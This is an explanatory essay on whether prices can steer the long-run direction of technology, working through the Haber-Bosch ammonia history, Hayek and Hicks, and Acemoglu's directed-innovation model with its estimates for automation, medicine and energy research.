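# Can market prices steer the long-run direction of transformative technology?

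## What it means for prices to steer a technology

The direction of innovation is how research effort is divided among kinds of technology, such as how many chemists work on fertiliser and how many on explosives. It is distinct from the total amount of research. In a market economy, firms and investors decide much of this division, largely on the basis of expected profit. Profit depends on prices, which in turn depend on the property, patent, tax and liability laws that political bodies make. Since at least the 1930s, economists have debated how strongly prices influence the direction of innovation, whether the resulting direction is good, and whether governments could improve on it.

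### Fertiliser or explosives

In *Distorted Innovation* (2023), the MIT economist Daron Acemoglu uses the work of Fritz Haber and Carl Bosch to illustrate why the direction of technology matters. Early in the twentieth century, they worked out how to make ammonia from the nitrogen in air. Their work led to synthetic fertiliser, which raised crop yields enormously, and also to the large-scale production of explosives that killed millions of people. Few people would call the two equally valuable, which raises the question of what decided which of them the chemists worked on.

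Farmers' demand for fertiliser first steered the development of synthetic ammonia. Travis (2015), in *Nitrogen, Novel High-Pressure Chemistry, and the German War Effort (1900-1918)*, gives the commercial background. Until 1914 Chilean saltpetre, a mined nitrate, supplied two-thirds of the world's nitrogen fertiliser, and European buyers worried about the deposits running out and about Chile's monopoly. BASF, a German dye maker looking for new lines of business, saw substantial profits in a synthetic substitute. It tried electric arcs, switched to Haber's high-pressure method after a demonstration in 1909, and ran more than two thousand tests to find a cheap catalyst. In September 1913 it began production at Oppau, making twenty tons of ammonia a day, all of it for fertiliser.

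Making explosives required a further step, turning the ammonia into nitric acid. Chemists already knew how, and one plant in the Ruhr made 1,495 tons of acid that way in 1911. But Chilean nitrate was still the cheapest source of nitric acid, and Travis judges that under normal economic conditions the synthetic route could not have displaced even a small part of it.

Some invented figures show why that discourages research. Suppose acid made from Chilean nitrate sells at 100 marks a ton, and acid made from ammonia costs 130 marks a ton to produce. A chemist who cuts that cost to 120 earns the firm nothing, because buyers can still get acid for 100. If the Chilean supply is then cut off and the price rises to 200, the higher price alone makes the same improvement worth ten marks on every ton the firm sells.

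At the end of 1914 the Royal Navy cut off Germany's supply of Chilean nitrate. BASF writes in *1914*, a page of its company history, that it created synthetic ammonia to feed a growing population, and that the German government, short of ammunition, then gave ammonia production the highest priority. BASF's Oppau plant began turning its ammonia into nitric acid for the explosives industry. Travis (2015) points out in *The Synthetic Nitrogen Industry in World War I* that explosives became the first large-scale use of a process that BASF had built for farmers.

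The German state both sponsored the new plants and needed what they made, so the episode gives no way to separate the effect of a higher price from that of government money. The peacetime price itself depended on who owned the Chilean deposits and on ships being free to sail.

### Terms

Steering means deliberately changing the direction of innovation, through prices, funding or rules. By this definition, the German government steered in 1914, but BASF was only picking a project in 1900. A legislature steers by price when it taxes coal to move engineers into solar power, and by rule when it bans a line of research. Because steering is deliberate, prices strictly speaking only influence the direction of innovation, and people steer by changing them.

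An externality is a cost or benefit that falls on people outside a transaction and so is missing from its price. When a driver buys petrol, for example, the people whom climate change will harm have no say in the price. In Acemoglu's model, firms and scientists ignore such harms when they choose what to work on, so too much research goes into the harmful technology and too little into the cleaner alternative.

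A markup is the amount by which a price exceeds the cost of producing one more unit, as a share of that cost. A pill that costs $10 to make and sells for $15 has a markup of 50 per cent. Markups matter here because they are what an inventor lives on: given two drugs with equal sales, a profit-seeking laboratory prefers the one with the fatter margin, whether or not it does patients more good. Acemoglu's example is Yervoy, a melanoma drug that went on sale at $120,000 for a four-dose treatment and extends life by about four months. (The price alone does not give the markup. For that one also needs the cost of making another dose.)

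A public good is something that many people can use at once and that is hard to withhold from those who don't pay. Scientific results are often public goods. Haber published details of his early ammonia experiments in 1905, and any rival could use the numbers without paying him. The physical chemist Walther Nernst used them to argue that Haber had got his yields wrong, which provoked Haber into trying high pressure. The exchange had no market price, though it was worth a great deal to BASF and eventually to farmers.

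"Transformative technology" is the least settled of these terms. Here it means a technology usable across most of the economy that changes the growth rate or way of life in ways that are hard to reverse. Electricity is a clear example. In *The Transformative Potential of Artificial Intelligence*, Gruetzemacher and Whittlestone (2022) emphasize irreversibility. They consider a change practically irreversible if no group could undo it, however much will, knowledge and resources it had. Getting rid of electricity now would very likely kill a catastrophic number of people. They also count nuclear weapons as transformative in a narrower sense, because these permanently changed relations between great powers without spreading through the economy.

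If firms put research into a gadget that turns out to be useless, sales fall and the researchers move on, so an early mistake wastes a few years. Correction through prices helps much less when society cannot reverse the mistake.

### Hayek on knowledge

The classic defence of prices is an argument about knowledge. In *The Use of Knowledge in Society*, Hayek (1945) argued against central planning on the grounds that no single person or office has all the facts needed to run an economy well, such as which machines are idle, which ships are sailing half empty and who has surplus stock to sell. The people on the spot know these facts, but they cannot simply report them to a planning board, because statistics lump together items that differ in place and quality, and the right decision may depend on those differences.

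The people on the spot, by contrast, know little about the rest of the economy. Hayek's answer is the price system, and his example is tin. If someone finds a new use for tin, or a source of supply disappears, the price rises. Some firms use less tin and others switch to substitutes. The substitutes then become more expensive too, and their users adjust in turn. Hardly anyone involved knows why tin became scarcer, and Hayek thought it "very significant" that they don't need to know. He compared prices to "a system of telecommunications". He claimed only that people "move in the right direction", not that they adjust perfectly.

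Hayek's 1945 essay is about adapting to day-to-day change, and its claims are narrower than the view he is famous for, which the journalist David Warsh describes in *Deconstructing Hayek; does market get technology's direction right?* as the view that the market is the best judge of which technologies to develop. On scientific knowledge, Hayek concedes that a body of suitably chosen experts may well command the best of what is available, though someone still has to choose the experts. Research draws on both scientific knowledge and knowledge of particular circumstances. A committee of professors could have assessed Haber's calculations, but Bosch's engineers learned whether a steel tube would survive hot hydrogen at high pressure by bursting several.

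Inventing differs from buying tin in two further ways. First, tin already has a price, but synthetic ammonia had none in 1900. BASF had to guess at one from the price of nitrate and from estimates of how long Chile's reserves would last, which ranged from twenty years to over a century. Second, the cause of a tin shortage is irrelevant to a firm deciding how much tin to use this month, but whether a mine has run dry or its workers are on strike matters a lot to a firm about to spend ten years developing a substitute.

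The other gap is that prices can leave out harm to third parties. If smoke from a tin smelter ruins the orchard next door, the price of tin can reflect the scarcity of tin very well without reflecting any of the damage. Hayek's essay explains how people make use of knowledge that buyers and sellers act on. He does not claim that prices will include harm to third parties, and his argument provides no mechanism by which they would.

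His premise may also be becoming less true. Brynjolfsson and Hitzig (2025) argue in *AI's Use of Knowledge in Society* that powerful AI can turn local know-how into data that a head office can own, and process far more of it than any human manager could, making central control more workable than Hayek thought. They expect larger firms and less freedom for local managers. If they are right, the case for leaving decisions to the person on the spot is weaker. Either way, the smelter's neighbour is no better off unless whoever holds the data has a reason to care about the orchard.

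### Hicks on dear inputs

John Hicks had made a narrower claim in 1932 that bears more directly on invention. In *Distribution and Economic Progress*, a chapter of *The Theory of Wages*, he asked why so many inventions saved labour and so few saved capital, the stock example of the latter being wireless. He argued that a change in the relative prices of inputs "is itself a spur to invention", particularly to inventions that economise on whichever input has become relatively expensive. Capital in Europe had for centuries grown faster than the supply of labour, which made labour relatively expensive and led inventors to look for ways to save it. Hicks also considered whether labour-saving inventions get noticed more because they cause more trouble, or whether the physics of the day happened to favour machinery, but he thought neither explanation was enough.

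Hicks called inventions prompted by a price change "induced" and all others "autonomous". He saw no reason for autonomous inventions to favour saving either labour or capital in the long run, though he allowed that science might favour one for quite long periods. The claim that prices steer technology is therefore about a tendency, and it allows for discoveries that prices did not prompt.

Inventions induced by a change in prices do not necessarily benefit labour. Some are profitable only at the new prices. These help the economy adjust, and Hicks was certain that labour's total income still rises when capital grows and inventions of this type follow. Others would have been profitable even at the old prices, had anyone known of them, and the price change only prompted people to look. Hicks thought these were uncommon, but they can lower labour's total income as well as its share. A search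 prompted by a scarcity can therefore produce an invention that does far more than relieve that scarcity.

Hicks did not explain how higher wages would lead firms to seek inventions that save labour. The obvious objection is that a firm gains exactly as much from saving a mark's worth of coal as from saving a mark's worth of wages. One reply is that a firm's incentive to save an input depends on that input's share of total cost. If wages make up 60 of every 100 marks a firm spends, an invention that cuts its need for labour by a tenth saves 6 marks. If wages rise to 70 of every 100, the same invention saves 7. But an input's share can fall even as its price rises, if firms can easily use less of it.

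Economists built models along these lines in the 1960s. In *Localized and Biased Technologies*, Acemoglu (2014) finds them hard to accept because they had firms maximise the current rate of cost reduction, when one would expect firms to maximise profit over time. Economists then had no workable way to model inventors who do research to earn monopoly profits. Models from 1998 onwards do this by having inventors own what they invent and work on the inventions that are most profitable to own.

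### Three questions and four answers

Disputes about whether prices can steer technology tend to conflate three questions: whether prices influence the direction of innovation, whether they lead to a good direction, and whether anything else can do better.

Whether prices influence the direction of technology is a question of cause and effect, and one can answer it without any view on what research is good for. Hicks proposed an answer, and the nitrate story fits it, but one case cannot show how large the effect usually is.

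Judging whether a technology's direction is good requires a standard. Acemoglu notes that Americans in the 2010s spent about $10 billion a year on antibiotics and over $30 billion on dietary supplements, for which he finds no well-established evidence of effectiveness. These figures measure sales rather than research, and people may benefit from supplements in ways that trials do not detect. But a laboratory that directed its research toward the larger market would not obviously be doing more good. Arrow's *The Organization of Economic Activity* gives a general account of when private incentives and social value agree, setting out the conditions under which competitive markets allocate resources efficiently and those under which they fail.

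Even if prices fail to steer a technology well, a government might not succeed either. Harold Demsetz made this point in 1969, when he accused economists of a "nirvana approach" that compared an imperfect market with an ideal. He argued that people actually have to choose "between alternative real institutional arrangements" (quoted in Conversable Economist, *Harold Demsetz Dissecting the Nirvana Viewpoint*, 2021). His main target was a paper Arrow published in 1962 on how markets allocate resources to invention (Essential Scholars, 2023).

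Demsetz's demand is fair, and it applies in both directions. Acemoglu grants that governments have a long record of backing losers. He also cites a study of US defence research, which found that traditional contracts had become less effective over time, while contracts offering open-ended support for new areas produced more successful innovations. Government intervention can therefore take several forms, some better than others. Acemoglu himself concentrates on externalities and markups because one can try to measure them, and officials can correct for them without guessing which technology will win.

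Many bad arguments come from treating an answer to one of these questions as an answer to another. Evidence that expensive petrol leads to more efficient engines shows that prices influence technology, but not that the price of petrol is right. Similarly, proof that firms neglect some line of research does not show that a ministry would notice it.

Four answers to the question of steering are in play:

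1. Prices suffice under settled law: given secure property, patents and contracts, firms in search of profit will find better directions than anyone who tries to direct them.
2. Prices suffice once corrected: governments should charge for harms and pay for benefits that the market leaves out, and then let firms choose.
3. Some choices need rules or public funding, because no price that a government could realistically set would do the job.
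4. Nobody can choose the direction: technologies come when earlier discoveries make them possible, or out of a competition that no participant controls, and prices and policies at most change the timing.

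## How profit directs research, and how strongly

The first two answers depend on research following prices closely. If it doesn't, neither settled law nor a corrective tax would do much to change its direction. According to the fourth answer, prices affect little besides timing. Economists have a fairly complete model of how profit directs research, and several measurements of how strongly it does so, based on patents and new drugs.

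### Choosing a sector

Acemoglu's model has two sectors and a fixed number of scientists. Each scientist picks a sector and invents a machine for its workers. She owns the invention and keeps the profit on every machine sold. Less efficient imitators could copy the machine, so she sets her markup just low enough to keep them out.

Suppose bricklayers in one sector build brick houses and carpenters in the other build timber ones. A scientist's earnings from a bricklaying machine equal the profit on each copy times the number of copies sold. That number rises with the number of bricklayers and with the price of brick houses, because bricklayers buy more equipment when their work sells for more.

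If bricklaying machines earn more than inventions in the other sector, scientists move into bricklaying research. Their inventions make brick houses more plentiful, which lowers the price of the houses and the profit on the next bricklaying machine. Scientists stop moving when they can expect the same income in either sector. Like Hayek's users of tin, they don't need to know why one sector pays better.

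### More users or higher prices

If the number of bricklayers doubles, each bricklaying machine has twice as many potential users, which draws research towards bricklaying. This is the market-size effect. But twice as many bricklayers also build more brick houses, which lowers the price of brick houses relative to timber ones. That draws research towards carpentry, and this pull towards technologies whose products are scarce is the price effect.

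The elasticity of substitution, σ, determines which effect is larger. It is the percentage by which employers cut their relative use of one kind of labour when its relative wage rises by 1 per cent, so it is high when buyers readily swap one product for the other. In Acemoglu's equations, doubling the number of bricklayers multiplies the relative profit on a bricklaying machine by 2^((σ − 1)/σ), before any scientists change fields. If σ is 2, that is a gain of 41 per cent. σ might be around 2 for bricklayers and carpenters, since a family can live in either a brick or a timber house. It is lower for bricklayers and roofers, because a wall without a roof is worth little. If σ is 0.5, doubling the number of bricklayers halves the relative profit on their machines, and research goes into roofing. When σ is 1, the two effects cancel.

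The same rule applies to raw materials. When σ is above 1, more expensive petrol makes petrol engines less profitable to improve than electric motors, so research shifts away from petrol engines. When σ is below 1, meaning that substitutes are poor, research moves towards the sector that uses the expensive resource. Hicks expected inventors to economise on whatever had become expensive, but in Acemoglu's model they work harder on the sector that needs it only when substitutes are poor.

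Acemoglu cites one historical case in which research seems to have followed market size and one in which another force seems to have been stronger. During the American Civil War, the Union navy cut off Southern cotton, and British mills turned to Indian cotton, which their spinning machines could not handle. The economist Walker Hanlon found that patents on spinning surged while patents on weaving did not, which suggests that inventors were following the new market for machines suited to Indian cotton. After the Dust Bowl ruined soils in the American Midwest in the 1930s, however, Jacob Moscona found that agricultural research shifted towards the crops that had suffered most. If market size had been the stronger force, one would expect inventors to have given up on those crops.

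*The Directions of Technical Change* (2026) extends this logic to many tasks at once and to which technologies firms adopt. If the economy can't easily substitute one task for another, value concentrates on the scarcest task, and firms adopt only technologies that improve it. As substitution gets easier, prices even out, and firms adopt a much wider range of improvements.

In Acemoglu's model, whatever σ is, technology never shifts against a kind of worker that becomes more plentiful, and it generally shifts in a way that raises the relative demand for them. If substitution is easy enough, the shift can even leave those workers better paid, relative to the rest, than before. Acemoglu suggests this might help explain why technology has increasingly favoured educated workers over the past eight decades while their numbers were growing.

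### When one technology takes all the research

So far, a scientist's chance of success has not depended on others' earlier discoveries. Acemoglu adds path dependence, which means that past progress on one technology makes further progress on it easier than progress on its rivals. He measures it with a parameter δ, which ranges from 0 (no path dependence) up to but not including 1.

If bricklaying technology is n times as advanced as carpentry technology, path dependence makes a scientist in bricklaying n^δ times as productive as one in carpentry. Meanwhile the lead has made brick houses cheaper, and the relative profit on a bricklaying machine changes in proportion to n^(−1/σ). Multiplying the two gives the relative reward for working in bricklaying:

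relative reward = k × n^(δ − 1/σ)

Here k stands for everything else that matters, such as markups, resource prices and the number of workers in each trade.

If σ is 2, then 1/σ is 0.5, and each doubling of bricklaying's lead cuts the relative profit on a bricklaying machine by 29 per cent. If δ is 0.2, the same doubling makes research in bricklaying 15 per cent more productive, so the reward for that research still falls by 19 per cent and scientists drift back to carpentry. If δ is 0.6, productivity rises by 52 per cent, the reward rises by 7 per cent, and still more scientists move to bricklaying.

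When δ is below 1/σ, research settles on a mix of the two technologies. In the dynamic version of the model, all the scientists work on whichever technology lags until the two are in balance, and then both advance together. When δ is above 1/σ, the balance is unstable, and research ends up in a single technology from almost any starting point.

The *Online Appendices for Distorted Innovation* contain the proof for a simpler version in which all the scientists choose at once. Above the threshold, there is an equilibrium in which everyone works on bricks and another in which everyone works on timber. A scientist who switched fields alone would have no colleagues there to make her productive, so she stays, even if the whole group would do better in the other field.

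The effect of a small early price difference depends on which side of the threshold the economy is on. Below it, a temporary difference has no lasting effect on the mix of technologies, because scientists return to the old balance once prices do. A permanent difference shifts the balance permanently, and path dependence magnifies the shift. With σ at 2 and no path dependence (δ = 0), doubling the number of bricklayers eventually doubles the ratio of bricklaying to carpentry technology. With δ at 0.25 it quadruples the ratio, and with δ at 0.4 it multiplies it by 32.

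Above the threshold, a temporary difference in profit can permanently decide which technology wins. This example keeps σ at 2 and δ at 0.6, and assumes the two technologies would pay equally well if they were equally advanced. If carpentry is nine-tenths as advanced as bricklaying, a profit advantage of just over 1 per cent is enough to attract all the scientists. Once carpentry has pulled ahead, they will stay even if the advantage disappears. But if carpentry has fallen to half of bricklaying's level, it needs an advantage of 7 per cent. At a tenth it needs 26 per cent, and at a hundredth 58 per cent. These figures count only current profits; scientists who look further ahead would also have to guess which technology their colleagues would choose. A government that wanted to promote the lagging technology could do so cheaply early on, but would have to spend much more later.

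### Energy prices and patents

American inventors filed 10 patents on solar energy in 1972, 36 in 1973, 104 in 1974 and 218 in 1975. *Lessons From Patents* (Popp, 2003) gives these figures in a summary of Popp's 2002 study, which measured how patenting in 11 energy technologies responded to energy prices between 1970 and the early 1990s. He used each technology's share of all American patent applications instead of a raw count, so that a change in patent law affecting every field would cancel out. He also assumed that inventors base their expectations on past prices, giving recent years more weight. He estimated that a 10 per cent rise in energy prices eventually raises energy patenting by about 3.5 per cent, with more than half of the effect occurring within five years.

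Patenting responds to energy prices quickly but modestly. At this elasticity, even doubling energy prices would raise patenting by less than 30 per cent, so the twentyfold jump in solar patents was far from typical.

Patenting in most of these technologies peaked in the late 1970s, although energy prices kept rising until 1981. Popp's explanation is that inventors had used up the easier improvements. He checked this with citations, assuming that later inventors cite more useful patents more often. Newer energy patents received fewer citations than otherwise expected. When he replaced the citation measure with a simple time trend, higher prices appeared to reduce patenting. He takes this as proof that researchers must control properly for the state of knowledge. It also means that the sign of the price effect depends on how they do so.

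Prices can change the direction of research as well as the amount. Before 1990, American law required most new coal-fired power plants to fit scrubbers that removed 90 per cent of the sulphur dioxide from their smoke. Popp found that inventors made these scrubbers cheaper to run but no better at removing sulphur, because nobody would pay for a plant to remove more than 90 per cent. The Clean Air Act of 1990 introduced tradable permits, which made every further ton removed worth money. Inventors then filed fewer scrubber patents, but their inventions raised the share of sulphur removed.

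The main evidence for cars comes from *Carbon taxes, path dependency and directed technical change* (Aghion, Dechezleprêtre and colleagues, 2016), which sorted patents from 80 countries into dirty ones, for combustion engines, and clean ones, for electric, hybrid and hydrogen vehicles. Firms that faced higher fuel prices, including tax, patented more clean technology and less dirty technology. Firms also tended to stay with whichever kind they had patented before. Acemoglu re-estimated the effect for 3,412 firms in 58 countries between 1986 and 2005, and found that a 1 per cent rise in fuel prices eventually lowers the ratio of dirty to clean patents by about 1.9 per cent. With ten-year instead of five-year intervals, the figure drops to 1.2 per cent, and the coefficient behind it is 1.6 times its standard error, which is too small to rule out chance by the usual standard.

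Even where firms respond, individual inventors may not switch fields. *Induced Innovation, Inventors, and the Energy Transition* (Dugoua and Gerarden, 2023) estimates that raising the price of natural gas by the social cost of carbon, the estimated damage from its emissions, would increase clean electricity patents by about a third over the medium run. But very few of the inventors in the study held patents on both clean and dirty energy. Scientists in Acemoglu's model move freely between sectors. Because real inventors mostly stay in one, a shift in direction has to come largely from people already in the favoured field doing more and from newcomers choosing it. That should make the response slower than in the model and limit it to the rate at which people can be trained.

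### Drug markets and ageing workforces

It's hard to tell whether a large market causes research or research creates the market, because a good new drug increases sales of drugs for that disease. In *Market Size in Innovation*, Acemoglu and Linn (2004) addressed this by using changes in the American population, which drug companies didn't cause. As the baby boomers aged, the market for drugs taken by young adults shrank relative to the market for those taken by older people. A 1 per cent larger market led to 4 to 6 per cent more new drugs, depending on the version of the paper and which drugs they counted. The result mostly held when they controlled for changes in the science of drug discovery.

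This is a very strong response, and other medical studies have found weaker ones. Byrski, Gaessler and Higgins (2021), in *Market Size and Research*, studied the decade after the introduction of Medicare Part D, the American government's prescription drug subsidy for older people. They found no causal effect of market size on biomedical research, apart from limited signs of a response among company scientists doing applied work. Acemoglu, using data on 279 diseases in 193 countries, found that a 1 per cent increase in the harm a disease does in a country raises the number of research articles on it by only 0.11 per cent.

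These results conflict less than they seem to, because they measure different stages of research. Acemoglu and Linn counted drugs reaching the market, where firms earn money from sales. A university biologist who publishes an article earns nothing extra when more patients have insurance. Amy Finkelstein's study of vaccines, which Acemoglu also reviews, fits this explanation. After American policy changes made six vaccines more profitable, clinical trials of new versions rose 2.5-fold, but she found no matching rise in patents. Acemoglu takes this to mean that the necessary knowledge already existed and firms only needed a reason to use it. Disease burden is also a poor measure of market size, since many sick people can't pay for treatment. Medical research worldwide responds to rich countries' disease burden but not to that of poor countries.

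Acemoglu and Pascual Restrepo studied automation using population ageing, another change that inventors don't control. Countries age at different rates, and those with fewer workers in early and middle adulthood have more use for machines that do manual work. Acemoglu's re-estimate, which covers 66 countries from 1986 to 2015, relates patents to the change in the ratio of older to younger workers forecast for the following 15 to 20 years. An expected increase of 1 per cent in this ratio is associated with a long-run increase of about 1.14 per cent in automation patents relative to other patents.

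### Do the estimates rule out lock-in?

Acemoglu uses the automation, medical and car data to estimate δ and σ. Since the threshold is δ = 1/σ, the figure to watch is the product δσ, which has to be below 1 for research to settle on a mix. These are his estimates at five-year intervals:

| Field | Change of 1 per cent in | Long-run response | δ | σ | δσ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Automation | Ratio of older to younger workers | 1.14% more automation patents, relative to others | 0.23 | 1.69 | 0.40 |
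| Medicine | Harm done by a disease | 0.11% more research articles | 0.07 | 1.10 | 0.08 |
| Cars | Fuel price | 1.89% fewer dirty patents, relative to clean | 0.19 | 2.73 | 0.53 |

All three products are well below 1, but this is weaker evidence against lock-in than it looks, because the method almost guarantees that result. Acemoglu estimates δ from how quickly a country or firm with an unusual lead in one technology drifts back towards its normal mix. He then calculates σ from the long-run response, using an equation that is valid only if research has already settled on a mix. For automation and medicine, the formula in the *Online Appendices for Distorted Innovation* amounts to σ = (1 + R)/(1 + δR), where R is the long-run response. Multiplying both sides by δ gives δσ = (δ + δR)/(1 + δR), which is below 1 for any positive R as long as δ is below 1. The formula for cars has the same property.

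So the data can really only test whether δ is below 1, and the estimate of δ is not very stable. It rises from 0.23 to 0.81 when Acemoglu restricts the automation data to the OECD's mostly rich member countries, still at five-year intervals. The product is then about 0.93. Research would still settle on a mix, but path dependence would magnify any price difference more than tenfold, compared with less than twofold under the main estimate.

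The regressions also can't detect a worldwide drift towards one technology, because they compare countries or firms with one another in the same period. Every car maker could be stuck with petrol while each moved back and forth around its own average. Acemoglu himself asks readers to treat the numbers with "ample caution". They are much better evidence that research responds to prices than that it can't get stuck.

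### Demand-pull and technology-push

Economists call the influence of buyers on invention demand-pull, and the influence of earlier discoveries technology-push. Hötte (2023), in *Demand-pull, technology-push, and the direction of technological change*, compared the two and found evidence only for technology-push. She mapped 307 American manufacturing industries from 1977 to 2012 as two linked networks, one showing which industries buy from which, and the other showing which industries' patents cite which. She tested whether growth in an industry's market led to more patents five years later.

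Hötte finds that an industry's past output had no detectable effect on its patents. The estimated effect is 0.0035, with a standard error about four times as large. Growth among an industry's customers made no difference either. Past patents mattered a great deal. An industry with 1 per cent more patents in one period had about 1.05 per cent more in the next, which suggests that leads in invention grow over time. Industries also patented more when the industries whose work they cited were patenting more, though this result weakens when Hötte adds her full set of controls.

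Hötte's method relies on instruments, variables meant to isolate cause from coincidence, and they fail a standard validity test in every version of her main results. She also had to assign patents to industries by technical class, which is only a rough match. In her data, makers of fasteners, buttons and pins rank among the country's ten most inventive industries, which she attributes to the matching. Where patents are assigned to the wrong industry, a real response to demand in one industry would appear under another.

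But at least two explanations for the null result are better than bad data. One is that Hötte counted all of an industry's patents, whereas the energy and car studies looked at how inventors divide their efforts among rival technologies. If higher fuel prices lead car makers to file a thousand battery patents instead of a thousand engine patents, Aghion and colleagues would record a large effect and Hötte would record none. An older study by Richard Newell, Adam Jaffe and Robert Stavins fits this explanation well. In Sears catalogues from 1957 to 1993, they found that air conditioners and water heaters became more efficient when energy prices rose, without any significant change in the overall pace of improvement. Hötte also found that industries that became more important as suppliers later used more labour and less capital, so in her data demand is related to the kind of technical change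 even though it has no visible effect on the amount.

The other explanation is that firms do their research before an expected rise in sales, so a regression of patents on past sales misses this research. Acemoglu and Restrepo avoided the problem by using forecasts of ageing.

Push and pull also work together. In *Induced Innovation and Energy Prices*, a draft of his later article, Popp (1999) put both into one regression for 17 groups of energy technologies. In an average year, changes in the usefulness of existing knowledge moved patenting by 6.8 per cent and changes in energy prices by 3.4 per cent. Even at the height of the energy crisis, prices added only 5.2 per cent. The draft has a higher price elasticity than the published article, so if anything these figures overstate the effect of prices. High energy prices produced no great burst of invention where earlier work had left little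 chance of success, but the response could be very fast where a lot was still undone. Popp suspects that some of the first patents after the crisis were ideas that inventors already had "off the shelf".

The distinction between the amount of research and its direction probably explains most of the disagreement. Prices substantially affect which of several workable technologies firms develop, but have a much weaker effect on which technologies are workable. On this evidence, the fourth answer is wrong about which workable technologies firms develop, but may well be right about which technologies are workable.

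### Known alternatives

All of these studies follow technologies that people could already name. Solar cells existed before the oil crisis, and electric cars existed before the fuel taxes that Aghion and colleagues studied. In Acemoglu's model, scientists choose between two sectors that exist from the start, and they know how hard it is to invent something in each. Popp dropped any technology for which the patent office had no clear category. That was a sensible way to get reliable counts, but his results would miss any invention prompted by high prices that was too new to have a category.

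The evidence also covers short time spans. The inventors Popp studied responded within a few years, and the car data cover two decades. The longest forecast is of ageing over 20 years. Firms deciding whether to develop robots for an older workforce could make that forecast from population figures, because everyone who will be 56 in 20 years is already 36. BASF had no such figures in 1900 when it tried to guess how long Chile's nitrate would last, and a firm at the start of a new technology usually knows less than BASF did.

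## Where private profit and social value part

Research that closely follows profit can still go in a poor direction, because an inventor's earnings can differ from her invention's value to society. Acemoglu derives a formula for the gap between the market's mix of technologies and the best one, and estimates that gap for automation, health care and energy. Other economists have found ways research can go wrong even when successful inventors earn exactly what their inventions are worth.

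### A formula for the distortion

The formula compares the market's mix with the one that a benevolent planner would choose. The planner can move scientists between two sectors but has to leave prices, markups and taxes alone. Acemoglu assumes this partly because governments often can't remove markups or tax harm, and partly to separate the losses from misdirected research from all other losses. Call the sector with the larger markup or the larger harm sector 2, and let n be the level of its technology divided by the level in sector 1. Then:

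best n ÷ market n = [(μ1/μ2) × (1 + μ2)/(1 + μ1) × (1 − τ2)/(1 − τ1)]^(σ/(1 − δσ))

A result of 1 means the market has the right mix of the two technologies. A result of 0.5 means its ratio of technology 2 to technology 1 is twice what it should be.

A firm in a sector with markup μ keeps μ/(1 + μ) of each dollar of sales as profit, or a third if the markup is 50 per cent. The first two terms in the brackets compare these shares in the two sectors. In the model, better technology in a sector raises total output in proportion to that sector's sales, but the inventor gains only in proportion to the part of those sales she keeps as profit. Too many scientists therefore choose the sector with the higher markup. If both sectors have the same markup, the terms cancel, and even very high markups do not distort the mix of research.

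A technology's harm to outsiders cancels a share, τ, of its contribution to output, and scientists ignore this externality. If τ is 0.1, the harm cancels a tenth of the benefit.

The exponent measures how far scientists move in response to a given error in their rewards. If buyers substitute easily between the two products (a high σ), prices in the favoured sector fall slowly, so many scientists enter before lower prices stop the inflow. Path dependence (δ) draws in still more. If σ is 2 and the terms in the brackets come to 0.95, an error of 5 per cent, the formula gives 0.90 without path dependence, 0.81 with δ at 0.25 and 0.60 with δ at 0.4. The exponent grows without limit as δσ approaches 1, so a modest mistake in estimating δ can produce a large one in the answer.

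### Automation, health care and energy

For automation, Acemoglu assumes equal markups and puts the harm at 0.07, so the terms in the brackets come to 0.93. With σ at 1.69 and δ at 0.23, the exponent is about 2.8. Raising 0.93 to that power gives 0.82, so the best ratio of automation to other technology would be 18 per cent lower than the market's. The table lists this result with the other two, and its range column covers the alternative regressions in the *Online Appendices for Distorted Innovation*.

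| Sector 2 compared with sector 1 | Terms in brackets | Exponent | Best mix ÷ market mix | Range | Welfare loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Automation and other technology | 0.93 | 2.8 | 0.82 | 0.34–0.83 | About 1% |
| Curative and preventive medicine | 0.50 | 1.2 | 0.43 | 0.11–0.45 | 5–6% |
| Dirty and clean energy | 0.87 | 5.7 | 0.44 | 0.37–0.74 | 2–3% |

The welfare loss for health is a share of health-care consumption, and the loss for energy, judging by how Acemoglu measures the harm, is a share of energy spending. The welfare losses are not shares of national income.

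The harm in the automation case falls on workers who lose their jobs. Studies suggest that their wages then drop by about 15 per cent, which Acemoglu takes as the premium their old jobs paid over the value of their time. A firm that replaces a worker saves the whole wage, but society saves only the value of her time, so the firm has too strong a reason to automate. If only half of all workers earn such a premium, the ratio rises to 0.91 and the welfare loss shrinks to 0.2 per cent.

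The *Online Appendices for Distorted Innovation* calculate τ by multiplying the wage premium by an estimate of how far robots reduce employment: 0.15 × (1/0.63) × 0.39 × 0.73 = 0.07. Here 0.15 is the wage premium, 0.63 is the share of the American population in work, 0.39 is the fall in that share for each extra robot per thousand industrial workers, and 0.73 is the stock of robots.

This arithmetic appears to be wrong by a factor of a hundred. As written, it implies that one more robot per thousand workers would put 39 per cent of the population out of work. The 0.39 only makes sense in percentage points, which is 0.0039 on the scale used for the 0.63. With that correction, τ is about 0.0007 and the ratio is about 0.998, which is hardly a distortion. Automation research may still be badly directed, since the calculation leaves out inequality and the other effects of job losses on a town,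 but the 0.82 figure is not good evidence that it is.

The health-care result depends on margins. Acemoglu sorted listed companies into a preventive group (basic care, diagnostics and vaccines) and a curative group (large drug makers and makers of high-tech equipment). From their accounts for 1980 to 2016, he estimated markups of 46 per cent for the preventive group and 170 per cent for the curative group. Preventive firms keep about 32 cents of each dollar of sales and curative firms about 63 cents, so the distortion is a factor of two before the exponent applies. He calls the markups "simply suggestive" because the accounts don't separate the business lines of companies that sell both kinds of product. Another method, which subtracts the cost of capital, gives markups of 51 and 135 per cent and a ratio of about 0.53, which is a smaller but still large gap.

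Acemoglu also tried to measure the health benefits directly. For 71 new technologies, he compared the cost with the gain in quality-adjusted life years, a unit that counts a year in poor health as less than a full year. A dollar spent on prevention bought about 60 per cent more health than a dollar spent on cures. Treating the shortfall for cures as a harm of 0.37 and ignoring markups gives a ratio of 0.58 or 0.59. In the published article, he says this method leads to "even larger technology distortions", but the distortion is smaller, because 0.58 is closer to 1 than 0.43 is. Only the welfare loss is larger, at 17 to 18 per cent. The two estimates are alternatives, and adding them would count part of the problem twice, because a high markup is one reason a dollar buys less health.

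The energy calculation starts from an estimate that each ton of carbon dioxide does $185 of damage worldwide, of which about 14 per cent, or $26, falls on the United States. Each dollar of American energy spending therefore does 13 cents of harm to Americans and 94 cents worldwide. Counting only the harm to Americans gives the ratio of 0.44, while counting all of it gives a ratio of practically zero, so the planner would all but end research on fossil fuels.

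So the largest difference among these results comes from deciding whose losses to count, which no measurement can settle. But the near-zero result shouldn't serve as a target, because the formula holds τ fixed while the mix changes, which is reasonable only when distortions are small. Taken literally, the welfare gain corresponding to the worldwide figure would multiply consumption about 900,000 times.

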